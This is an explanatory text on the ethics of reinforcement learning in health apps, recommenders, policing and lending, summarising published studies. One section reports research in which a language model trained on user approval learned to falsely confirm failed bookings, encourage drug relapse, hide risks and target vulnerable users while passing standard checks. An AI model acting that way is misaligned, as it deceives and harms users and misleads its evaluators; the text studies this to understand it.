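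Some health researchers have used reinforcement learning to experiment on people within the rules of clinical research. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion, but it sent none if sensors showed the person was already walking. The developers used these data to set up a version that learns, which they deployed in June 2019, according to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019).

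The programme also included HeartSteps II, a year-long study. Its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, records that a university review board approved the study before anyone enrolled. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* reports that all participants gave informed consent.

It is hard to tell whether such a program has learned anything about a particular person. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined data from 91 HeartSteps users. The program's estimates suggested that walking prompts always helped one user, but helped another only when that user's walking at that hour had been fairly regular. But the program chooses its actions partly at random, so such patterns can arise by chance, and a company that didn't test for this could easily mistake them for facts about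 its users. The researchers' test simulates users for whom the supposed pattern doesn't exist, reruns the algorithm on them many times, and counts how often an equally striking pattern appears.

The fullest public account of supervision comes from Oralytics, a program that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from Los Angeles dental clinics, who each took part for 70 days. The patients had toothbrushes with sensors, and twice a day the program decided whether to send a prompt to their phones. Every Sunday it updated a single policy using everyone's data.

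The reward was brushing quality minus a penalty, which applied when someone had recently received many prompts, or had received several and was already brushing well. The program was a form of bandit, an algorithm that chooses each action for its immediate reward, so without the penalty it would not have accounted for the irritation that today's prompt can cause next week.

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, set out the monitoring rules. Staff checked daily whether each participant's number of prompts lay between a lower and an upper limit. The software sorted faults into three levels:

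- **Red:** a fault that threatened participants or the trial's data, such as an unreasonable number of prompts. The engineers got an email at once.
- **Yellow:** a fault that hindered learning, such as missing sensor data. The engineers also got an email, but had more time to fix it.
- **Green:** a fault that mattered only for later analysis, provided that somebody recorded it.

If the program couldn't produce a new schedule of prompts, the system decided at random, with even odds, whether to send each prompt. If a new schedule didn't reach a phone, the phone used the last one it had received. These precautions were needed when the learning service went down in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. On another occasion, staff noticed on their dashboard that most participants had no prompts scheduled, and the engineers traced the fault to a server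 whose timeout was too short.

Trella and colleagues applied the resampling test from HeartSteps to 16 situations. The test supported the finding that an evening prompt helped people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also supported the finding that a morning prompt didn't help people who brushed almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, what looked like learning was probably chance. The paper gives good evidence that the program learned something, but no evidence that the prompts improved anyone's teeth, because the trial's main health analysis is left to separate work.

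Evidence on adaptive prompts in general is mixed. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review that isn't limited to reinforcement learning, pooled four randomised trials and found an average gain of 534 steps a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 79 steps to a gain of 1,147, and results varied widely between trials.

A larger study took place in India, where the charity ARMMAN sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and its health workers have time to call only some of them. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, used past records to estimate which mothers a call would help most. In a seven-week study of 23,003 participants, the resulting schedule reduced drops in engagement by about 30%. Because the program learned from old records,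 it had little need to try out calls at random. The harder ethical question is how to allocate scarce calls, since a mother whom the program ranks low may never get one.

### Research standards without an end date

Oralytics followed each person for 70 days, but a commercial recommender has no set end date, so some standards of human research are much harder for it to meet than others.

*Consent* is possible in a modified form. Nobody can agree in advance to each action of an adaptive program, because nobody knows which actions it will choose. But a trial participant can agree to the range of possible actions, the goal, the data and the duration, and a platform could ask its users for similar consent. It would tell them that it experiments on them, say what it varies, and offer a version that doesn't explore. It would also have to ask again whenever it changed the reward or added a new kind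 of action, because the earlier consent covered a different experiment. Refusing must also be practical, which is harder to ensure on a social network, where people who leave may lose touch with friends, than in a toothbrushing trial, where they lose a few reminders.

Researchers also need genuine uncertainty about which option is better to justify assigning people at random. An epsilon-greedy rule has no such requirement. Suppose one of two options works for 50% of people and the other works for 30%. A trial with 100 people on each would identify the better option more than 99% of the time. A system that explores 5% of the time would still give the worse one to 50,000 people every day, resulting in about 10,000 fewer successes a day. Tastes change, so some retesting is reasonable, and a system with many options and many kinds of user needs far more data than this. But it can explore less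 wherever the answer is clear.

Thompson sampling does this automatically, though researchers may limit it. Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt away from both 0 and 1 so that the data would support later analysis. As a result, it sometimes chose the option it estimated to be worse. That is easier to defend when the choice is whether to send a reminder to brush and the participant has agreed to take part.

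Research ethics also requires the uncertainty that justifies an experiment to be about the person's welfare. An app may not know which of two clips will hold a viewer's attention longer, even though any doctor could say which is more likely to disturb her sleep. Exploration that is well justified by uncertainty about the reward can then still fail the ethical standard.

*Fair selection* is difficult because people face different risks even when a lottery gives them all the same chance. A late notification, for example, harms an insomniac more than a sound sleeper. Trial staff can screen participants, and HeartSteps also blocked notifications while a person was driving. A platform often can't tell who is vulnerable, although it could exclude accounts it knows to be children's and limit how often it experiments on any one person. Fairness also depends on who benefits from the results. Oralytics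 recruited people at risk of dental disease, the group its findings are meant to help. Even in that trial, early participants supplied data that improved the policy for later ones.

*Stopping rules* apply only in part. An endless experiment can't have a closing date, but a company can set a level of harm at which it withdraws an option or stops exploring on a particular person. Oralytics' limits on prompts were a simple version of this. Such rules require a measure of harm, so a platform that records only engagement can't use them. Users can end the experiment by deleting the app, but those with a compulsion to use it are the least likely to do so. Stopping doesn't always undo the effects, as the short-video platform's bedtime campaign showed.

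*Review* adapts best of these standards, provided the board examines the rule for choosing actions rather than each action. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that a clinical trial must fix the algorithm's logic in its protocol. The program may update its estimates during the trial, but the researchers normally may not change how it learns. They test candidate algorithms beforehand on simulated participants built from earlier data. A commercial team revises its system constantly, so a single approval would soon be out of date and review would have to be repeated.

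Reviewers also need records, and even careful teams lose them. In one HeartSteps deployment, step counts arrived late, so the program used estimates to make decisions. The system later overwrote those estimates with the true counts, and nobody could reconstruct why the program had acted as it did. In a trial of MiWaves, an app that helps young adults cut down on cannabis, the developers fixed a bug mid-trial that had made the program misjudge the time of day. They recorded the new version, which let them separate the decisions made before and after the fix.

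### The case for experimenting anyway

A company that refuses to experiment still influences its users. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that fixed goals, such as 10,000 steps a day, can discourage people and even reduce their activity. A company that gave everyone the same goal would never find this out. Likewise, a company that launches a new feed for a million people at once exposes all of them to any flaws in it and has no comparison group to reveal those flaws. Trying the feed on 5% of them first is safer. A general ban on exploration would therefore leave people subject to untested rules and weaken off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's results from old logs and requires those logs to contain varied actions.

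Defenders can add that adaptive allocation treats participants better than a conventional trial does. With 1,000 participants and the two options that work for 50% and 30% of people, a trial that splits participants evenly produces 400 successes on average. A program that shifts people towards the better option as evidence comes in, so that 90% of them receive it, produces 480.

This comparison overstates the adaptive program's advantage, because researchers don't have to keep splitting people evenly once the answer is clear. They could run the trial on the first 200 people and give the more successful option to the remaining 800, which would also produce about 480 successes. Adaptive allocation has a real advantage when the best option differs between people or changes over time, but how much it differs has to be measured. When Trella and colleagues simulated Oralytics with a separate policy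 for each participant, average brushing quality was about 0.5% lower than with the shared policy, because 70 days provided too little data on each person.

Both defences also assume that a "better" option is better for the person who receives it. That assumption is fair in Oralytics, because the reward was mostly the quality of the person's own brushing. The assumption needs separate evidence for a video app whose reward is watch time.

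The claim that fixed rules teach nothing leaves open who learns from adaptive ones. The Oralytics researchers published their code, what went wrong, and the pattern that turned out to be chance, so other health researchers can also learn from the study's 79 participants. A company whose recommender explores on 50,000 people a day may learn far more about what changes behaviour, but it has no duty to tell those people, or anyone else, what it found.

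## Why maximising reward can favour changing people

A reinforcement-learning program tries different actions on people and learns to favour those that earn more reward, and some actions earn more because they change the person. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the program having any concept of a person. In a maze, a program can learn to step on a plate that opens a shortcut because higher rewards follow. In the same way, a recommender rewarded for watch time can learn to show alarming clips if they leave viewers anxious and anxious viewers watch for longer.

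*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes recommendation as reinforcement learning in which the user is part of the state. A recommendation's effect on the user is then part of the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. A reinforcement learner gets more reward by exploiting regularities in that function, and the mathematics does not distinguish the regularities a designer would want it to leave alone from the others.

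### A model in which the reward function can change

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function that stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of outside states and $A$ the set of actions, as in the ordinary theory. The new element, $\Theta$, is the set of *cognitive states* a person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything about her that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the joint probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, so one action can alter both. Each cognitive state $\theta$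 has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, which gives the score a person in that state would assign to an action and its result.

The same event can now get two different scores, so somebody has to decide whose score counts. A recommender that adds up clicks has already decided. Each click comes from the person as she is at that moment, and the system therefore maximises

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H),$$

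which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*, one of eight candidate objectives they compare. It sounds respectful, because it always defers to the current person. But the system's own actions help determine $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and all her later cognitive states, so it can also raise the total by bringing about ones that give higher scores.

Their main example concerns a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary outlook. Bob scores the two actions very differently depending on his state:

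| Bob's current outlook | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at each of $H$ steps. The first step gives a reward of $-100$ and each later one gives 100, so the total is $-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$. Doing nothing throughout earns $10H$. With two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction 20. With three, influence earns 100 and inaction 30, and the gap widens by 90 with each further step. Only a low discount factor would prevent this. If the process never ends, influence earns more than inaction at any discount factor above 0.55 per step.

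One objection is that the example's numbers were chosen to produce the result. If Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first push at minus a million, and no realistic run of later rewards would outweigh that. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep escalating forever. In practice, a recommender also receives clicks and seconds watched rather than considered scores for possible future selves, so a skip by a horrified viewer lowers its reward no more than a skip by a bored one.

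Maximising reward can favour influencing a person even if she does not approve of the influence once changed. In another of their examples, a person in her ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her changed state she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but all her scores are higher in the changed one. Over ten steps, the best policy for real-time reward influences her nine times and gets a total of 185, whereas leaving her alone gets 50. A recommender would receive much the same pattern of rewards from a viewer who clicks on more of everything when she is agitated.

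### Influence measured against inaction

People change anyway, so a definition of influence needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. The *inaction baseline* is the way a person's cognitive state would develop under that policy. Since chance plays a part, it is a probability distribution over whole histories $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

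$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if this inequality holds for every policy that maximises the objective. If even one of the best policies leaves people to develop as they otherwise would, there is no incentive in this sense, though a program may still happen to learn a best policy that changes them. Bob's case meets the definition when there are three or more steps, because every best policy then converts him, while under the inaction policy he keeps his ordinary outlook.

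The definition covers changes in people whatever their cause. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include side effects, such as when a system rewarded only for behaving unpredictably also changes people. Designers need to know about these changes too. An influence incentive alone therefore doesn't show that the program gains anything from the change, let alone that the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a digital trainer that nudges a tired woman called Diana off the couch. She resents the first nudge but welcomes the rest, and many people would side with the trainer.

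Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender, since a video app that recommends nothing shows a blank screen. For a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction because a site ranking by readers' votes would show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A company that used its existing feed as the baseline would not count any of the influence that feed already has.

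### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. Their theorem covers any finite process without chance in which a person has two possible cognitive states, the original $\theta_0$ and a changed one $\theta'$, and only a particular action can move her from the first to the second. She can never go back. Write $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ for the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run when it starts from outside state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s'$ be the outside state just after the change, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never cause it. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

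$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta') \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon .$$

If the changed person yields even slightly more reward per step than the original person ever could, a program that maximises real-time reward will change her whenever it counts enough future steps. Maximising real-time reward therefore creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

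In the proof, the system takes a fixed number of steps to reach the point where it can change the person, and any reward it gives up on the way has no effect on the long-run average. After the change, its lead in total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps. Because the process is finite, there are only finitely many policies to compare, so beyond some horizon the influencing policy earns more than any of the others. For example, if a campaign reduces an app's viewing by 300 minutes at the start and then adds one minute a day, it makes up the loss after 300 days.

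The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it describes the best policy, which a learning program may never find. It also doesn't discount future rewards. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, an extra minute every day forever is worth at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ minutes, so the 300-minute campaign would never be worthwhile. The requirement that the change be permanent matters less. Bob recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, but converting him still increases total reward because the system can keep influencing him.

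A system with a short horizon can still change people for the worse, as the clickbait example of Carroll and colleagues shows. A misleading headline earns more reward than ordinary news when the reader clicks, but it disillusions her, and she then responds less to everything the system shows. Suppose ordinary news earns 5, clickbait earns 8, and a disillusioned reader yields only 1 a step afterwards. A program that counts only one step chooses clickbait. Over five steps, ordinary news earns 25, while clickbait at the first step leads to a total of only 12. A program that counts all five therefore avoids clickbait, at least until the last step, when there is no later reward to reduce. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

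A longer horizon lets the program carry out plans that take many steps, gives those plans time to make up their early losses, and brings delayed losses into the calculation. The first two effects can favour a kind of influence that the third discourages. In one constructed case, a plan loses 10 at each of its first two steps, then gains 9, then 8, and keeps falling by 1 each step, eventually below zero, while doing nothing gains 1 a step. The plan is the better choice at horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one at every other horizon. A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10, hoping to make the system safer, would create an incentive to follow the plan. A real feed offers many kinds of influence, so lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could create an incentive to build a compulsive habit.

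It can even be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last if she watched it. The prediction covers the rest of the session, including the system's own later recommendations, so the choice is not the one-step decision it appears to be. Suppose the company repeatedly deploys the system, collects new sessions and retrains the predictor on them. Each retraining estimates how well the current policy does over a session, and each deployment picks the actions with the best estimates. These are the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough estimates, the cycle ends up at the policy a full reinforcement learner would choose. Retrained predictors therefore fail to plan ahead only when their target is immediate, such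 as the next click. Real estimates are noisy and audiences keep changing, and nobody has yet measured how much that weakens the effect.

### Incentives that a change of algorithm can reveal

Even a program with a horizon of one step can act on long-run incentives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, before Carroll and colleagues published their model. They call an incentive *present* when a behaviour would improve the program's performance, and *hidden* when the program learns as if the incentive did not exist. They worry that engineers who don't know an incentive is there may rely on it staying hidden, then reveal it by changing the training method while leaving the reward unchanged.

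They built two small tasks to check for this and called them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on each part of their code. In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The program can therefore make its future task easier by scoring worse now, much as a recommender might get less engagement from a viewer one week but make that viewer more predictable later.

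The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Whatever that move was, defecting earns the program half a point more now than cooperating, but cooperating adds a full point to its next reward. A program that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The designer sets the discount factor to 0, which should make the program ignore the next step and defect. Cooperation stands for influence because it gives up reward now to bring about a better situation later, so a program that cooperates fails the test.

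Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. With this addition, large populations often failed. Each learner still looked only one step ahead, but the selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier investments. A company that runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the best figures is selecting in a similar way, however far ahead each version looks.

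One failure occurred without any selection. Krueger and colleagues tested a program on the prisoner's dilemma using Q-learning, the table-based method from the pricing simulations, with a discount factor of 0 and 10% random exploration. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The program usually repeats its last move, so it mostly experiences cooperating after it has cooperated, which earns 0, and defecting after it has defected, which earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore appears to be the better move even for a single step. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

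Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. At each step a user of some type arrives, a small neural network picks the top article, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. It also makes them visit more or less often, depending on how much they like it. The network is trained only to predict clicks. In 20 paired trials, adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically shrinking to a single type within a few hundred steps. An audience of one type is easier to predict, so accuracy can improve while most types of user leave.

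The additional drift appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. A company could therefore test a weak early version of its recommender, find no problem, and then encounter one after improving it.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues used a program that predicts clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines how a program that uses full reinforcement learning could increase its reward by changing opinions. It describes two students who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because he recognised his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but an article about national politics will probably appeal only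 to the first. The system doesn't record what each student cares about, even though this affects how they respond to the next article.

Kasirzadeh and Evans draw this as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. One path runs from the recommendation to the user's recorded clicks and on to the reward, and designers want the program to exploit it. Another runs from the recommendation to her unrecorded opinions, then to her later clicks and the reward. *User tampering* is possible when the program can get more reward through the second path. A program engages in it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something other than what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. This test is narrower than the inaction baseline because it counts only changes in the program's behaviour that come from its power over opinions, and leaves out side effects.

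Designers cannot easily stop a system from earning reward by changing a user's tastes. A designer could hide all of the user's past reactions from the system, but it would then have nothing to learn from. The designer could instead reward the system according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start, but it would then keep serving those tastes after the user had developed new ones for her own reasons.

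To see whether a program would find the second path, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each click earns one point, and the discount factor is 0.999. There are five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation also models polarisation, loosely based on field research. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing ones tends to rise, up to a maximum of 75%, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. Centrists don't change.

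The Q-learning program developed a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried different sources to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her articles from the opposing side, although she seldom clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed her articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It didn't use this strategy with centrists, but served their existing taste. The same phases appeared with kinds of user that were not in its training.

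The program can get more clicks by changing the strong-left user. Showing her 30 left-wing articles, each with a 40% chance of a click, yields 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that chance to the 75% maximum, the program would average 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the remaining 22 left-wing articles, or 17.3 in all.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned about as much reward as the learned strategy. They see this as a further reason for concern, because the program kept converging on tampering although a safer policy would have done nearly as well. But the simple rule also polarises people, even though it isn't designed to, because a random choice among three sources gives a partisan user about three opposing articles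 in the first ten. The comparison does show that a company couldn't detect tampering from an unusually high number of clicks.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can tailor every sentence to the person it is talking to, which gives it more ways to affect her than a choice among three news sources. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the reward is the user's approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, whom other language models played, and those users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the verdicts and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different opening situations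 in four settings:

| Setting | Opening situations | Steps counted | Behaviour the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 76,800 | 1 | Encouraging users in harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs |
| Help with a booking | 12,800 | 2 | Saying that a failed booking had succeeded, or talking the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 25,600 | 2 | Leaving out the drawbacks so that the user would go ahead |
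| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | Agreeing strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model could discover it only through random variation in its own answers. Models from another family, Gemma-2, developed it too, including one with 27 billion parameters. These results did not require a long horizon. When Williams and colleagues tried counting reward over up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly, which they attributed to their method working poorly over long horizons.

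Realistically, not every user in a therapy-style conversation would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reran that setting with only 2% of users easy to win over in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from background information about their character and gave them bad advice, while giving the other 98% sound advice. The result held even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

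A small minority is enough because the model can treat users differently. Suppose harmful encouragement wins the approval of the vulnerable 2% and loses that of everyone else. A model that had to give all users the same answer would lose 98 approvals for every 2 it gained, but a model that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the 2% and keep everyone else's approval. The size of the minority therefore hardly affects whether targeting it increases reward, though it does affect whether anyone notices. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model. The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked.

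Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though training had never rewarded written reasoning. They are cautious about treating this as evidence of an intention to manipulate, because the reasoning a language model writes down may not be the process that produces its answer. The rewards alone explain the behaviour, whether or not the model intends to manipulate.

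### What simulated people can prove

An obvious weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers made up the people. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift in users' interests into their recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for polarisation themselves and call their model greatly simplified. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, and they describe their setting for risky actions as unrealistic. A sceptic can fairly say that the programs found manipulation because the researchers had built it in.

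The objection rules out using these studies to estimate how much real systems change real people. It has less force against what the studies set out to test, which is whether ordinary training methods will find and use an opportunity to change people when one exists. The researchers built in the opportunity but not the three-phase strategy or the selective bad advice. The result was also not guaranteed, since several programs failed to exploit an available incentive.

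Whether real people offer such opportunities depends on the setting. The polarisation rule is the most doubtful assumption, because the strategy works only if opposing articles strongly affect one person within a single session. The booking setting requires much weaker assumptions. Users can't see that the booking tool has failed, so a false confirmation will please almost anyone until they find out. Williams and colleagues add that their main result requires only a few users who reward the wrong things, perhaps because they like being told they are right or because they give the thumbs-up before the harm occurs.

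The researchers did not try the experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and, in a therapy-style setting, ethically doubtful. As evidence from people, they cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They consider this a conservative guide to what would happen with users, because a model usually knows nothing about its evaluators and can't exploit their individual weaknesses. This argument is persuasive about targeting but less so about deception in general, since a user who needs working code has a stronger reason to check it than someone paid to rate it. Meta's training on "love" reactions, where the answers that scored well were often warm farewells, suggests that approval from real users can also reward something other than help, though a friendly goodbye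 is much less harmful than encouraging drug use.

There is less evidence from live recommenders. YouTube's published gains don't show that its system gained reward by changing viewers, and Rawat points to a simpler explanation. Correcting for the old policy's choices nearly tripled nominations of videos outside the historical top ranks, so viewers were choosing from a different selection, whether or not their tastes had changed. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to vary only the horizon for randomly chosen users, then measure their preferences and beliefs outside the feed as well as their clicks.

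## Feedback loops in policing, lending and other decisions about groups

A recommender records how viewers react to nearly everything it shows them. Systems that guide patrols, loans or hiring collect more one-sided data. A police force logs the offences its officers find where they patrol, and a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to her. Each decision therefore determines part of the data used for the next. If the system starts out treating two groups differently, their records will also differ. This feedback can keep harming one group even when the program plans only one step ahead and gains nothing from changing anyone.

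### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police record contains 60 incidents from North and 40 from South, perhaps because more officers used to work in North. The force sends out 100 patrols a week, and a patrol in either district finds an incident one time in ten.

If the force allots patrols in proportion to the record, North gets 60 and South gets 40. The patrols find six incidents in North and four in South, so the record becomes 66 to 44, and North's share is still 60%. On average, it stays at that level indefinitely. Each week's data appear to confirm that North has more crime, although they reflect only where the officers went.

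If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, North's record grows by ten incidents a week and South's stays at 40. North's record reaches 160 after ten weeks and 580 after a year, and its share of the total approaches 100%.

This can harm both districts. With patrols at 60 to 40, an offence in North is one and a half times as likely to enter the record as the same offence in South, so people in North face more stops and arrests for the same conduct. People in South get less protection. The software can produce this result without information about race or income and without anyone intending it.

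### The urn model and its correction

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They had in mind PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used to decide where to patrol. PredPol uses only data on past incidents and assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, like aftershocks of an earthquake.

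The model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Every day the force draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends its one officer to the matching district, so a district's chance of getting the officer equals its share of the balls. If the officer finds an incident, the force adds another ball of that colour.

When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The share therefore doesn't show that the districts are alike, however long the process runs. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If it starts with 6 red and 4 black, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is about 15 points.

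Unequal crime rates have a larger effect. If an officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to one district and 11% to the other, Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer in the urn model eventually goes only to the second. The two colours grow like savings accounts with slightly different interest rates, where the account with the higher rate ends up with nearly all the money.

The proof shows where the process ends up but not how quickly, and it can take a long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the district with less crime still gets only about 40% of the visits, on average, once the urn holds more than 16,000 balls. Its fair share would be 48%. The process runs faster if the system discards old data, as PredPol does by training only on data from a limited period. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of vanishing each day. They used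 estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day for two areas of Oakland, California. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn came to send the officer only to the first area, which should have received 56.7% of the visits.

Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers are. If these reports get the same weight as the officers' discoveries, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60%. Ensign and colleagues stress that this is still wrong, but it is much closer to the true share than 100%. The improvement depends on reports matching true crime in every district. The researchers assume this, but they also cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

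Their correction discards some of the discovered incidents from the data, and it discards a larger share in districts the police visit more often. In the example of North and South, the force would keep each incident from North with 40% probability and each from South with 60% probability. Six discoveries in North and four in South would then both shrink to an average of 2.4, so the new data would correctly show equal crime. A police force can do this without access to the software's code, because the correction changes only the inputs. In 300 simulated years of PredPol in Oakland, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly and did not settle at the right ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it.

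The correction adjusts for where officers look, but not for differences in what they record. If officers in North log minor offences that their colleagues in South ignore, the filtered record will still overstate crime in North. The goal of the correction is to give each district a share of police equal to its share of crime, but a city might reasonably prefer to send patrols where they prevent the most serious harm.

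### When a fairness rule for loans helps or harms

A district can suffer from too much police attention, and a group of borrowers can likewise suffer from too many loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to people after a bank has lent to them. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that someone with credit score $x$ repays. Her score changes by $c_+$ if she repays and by $c_-$, a negative number, if she defaults. The expected change is

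$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

In simulations of lending, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan therefore raises her score on average only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds (about 67%). If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. A bank that maximises profit therefore turns away people with a chance between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness rule can help by getting loans to them.

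For a whole group, the average change is

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau(x)$ is the probability that the bank lends to them. The model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. As an invented example, divide a disadvantaged group into five equal parts whose chances of repaying are 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%, and let the bank lend to the safest first:

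| Share of the group that gets loans | Repayment chance of the last part added | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.25 |
| 80% | 45% | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −15 |

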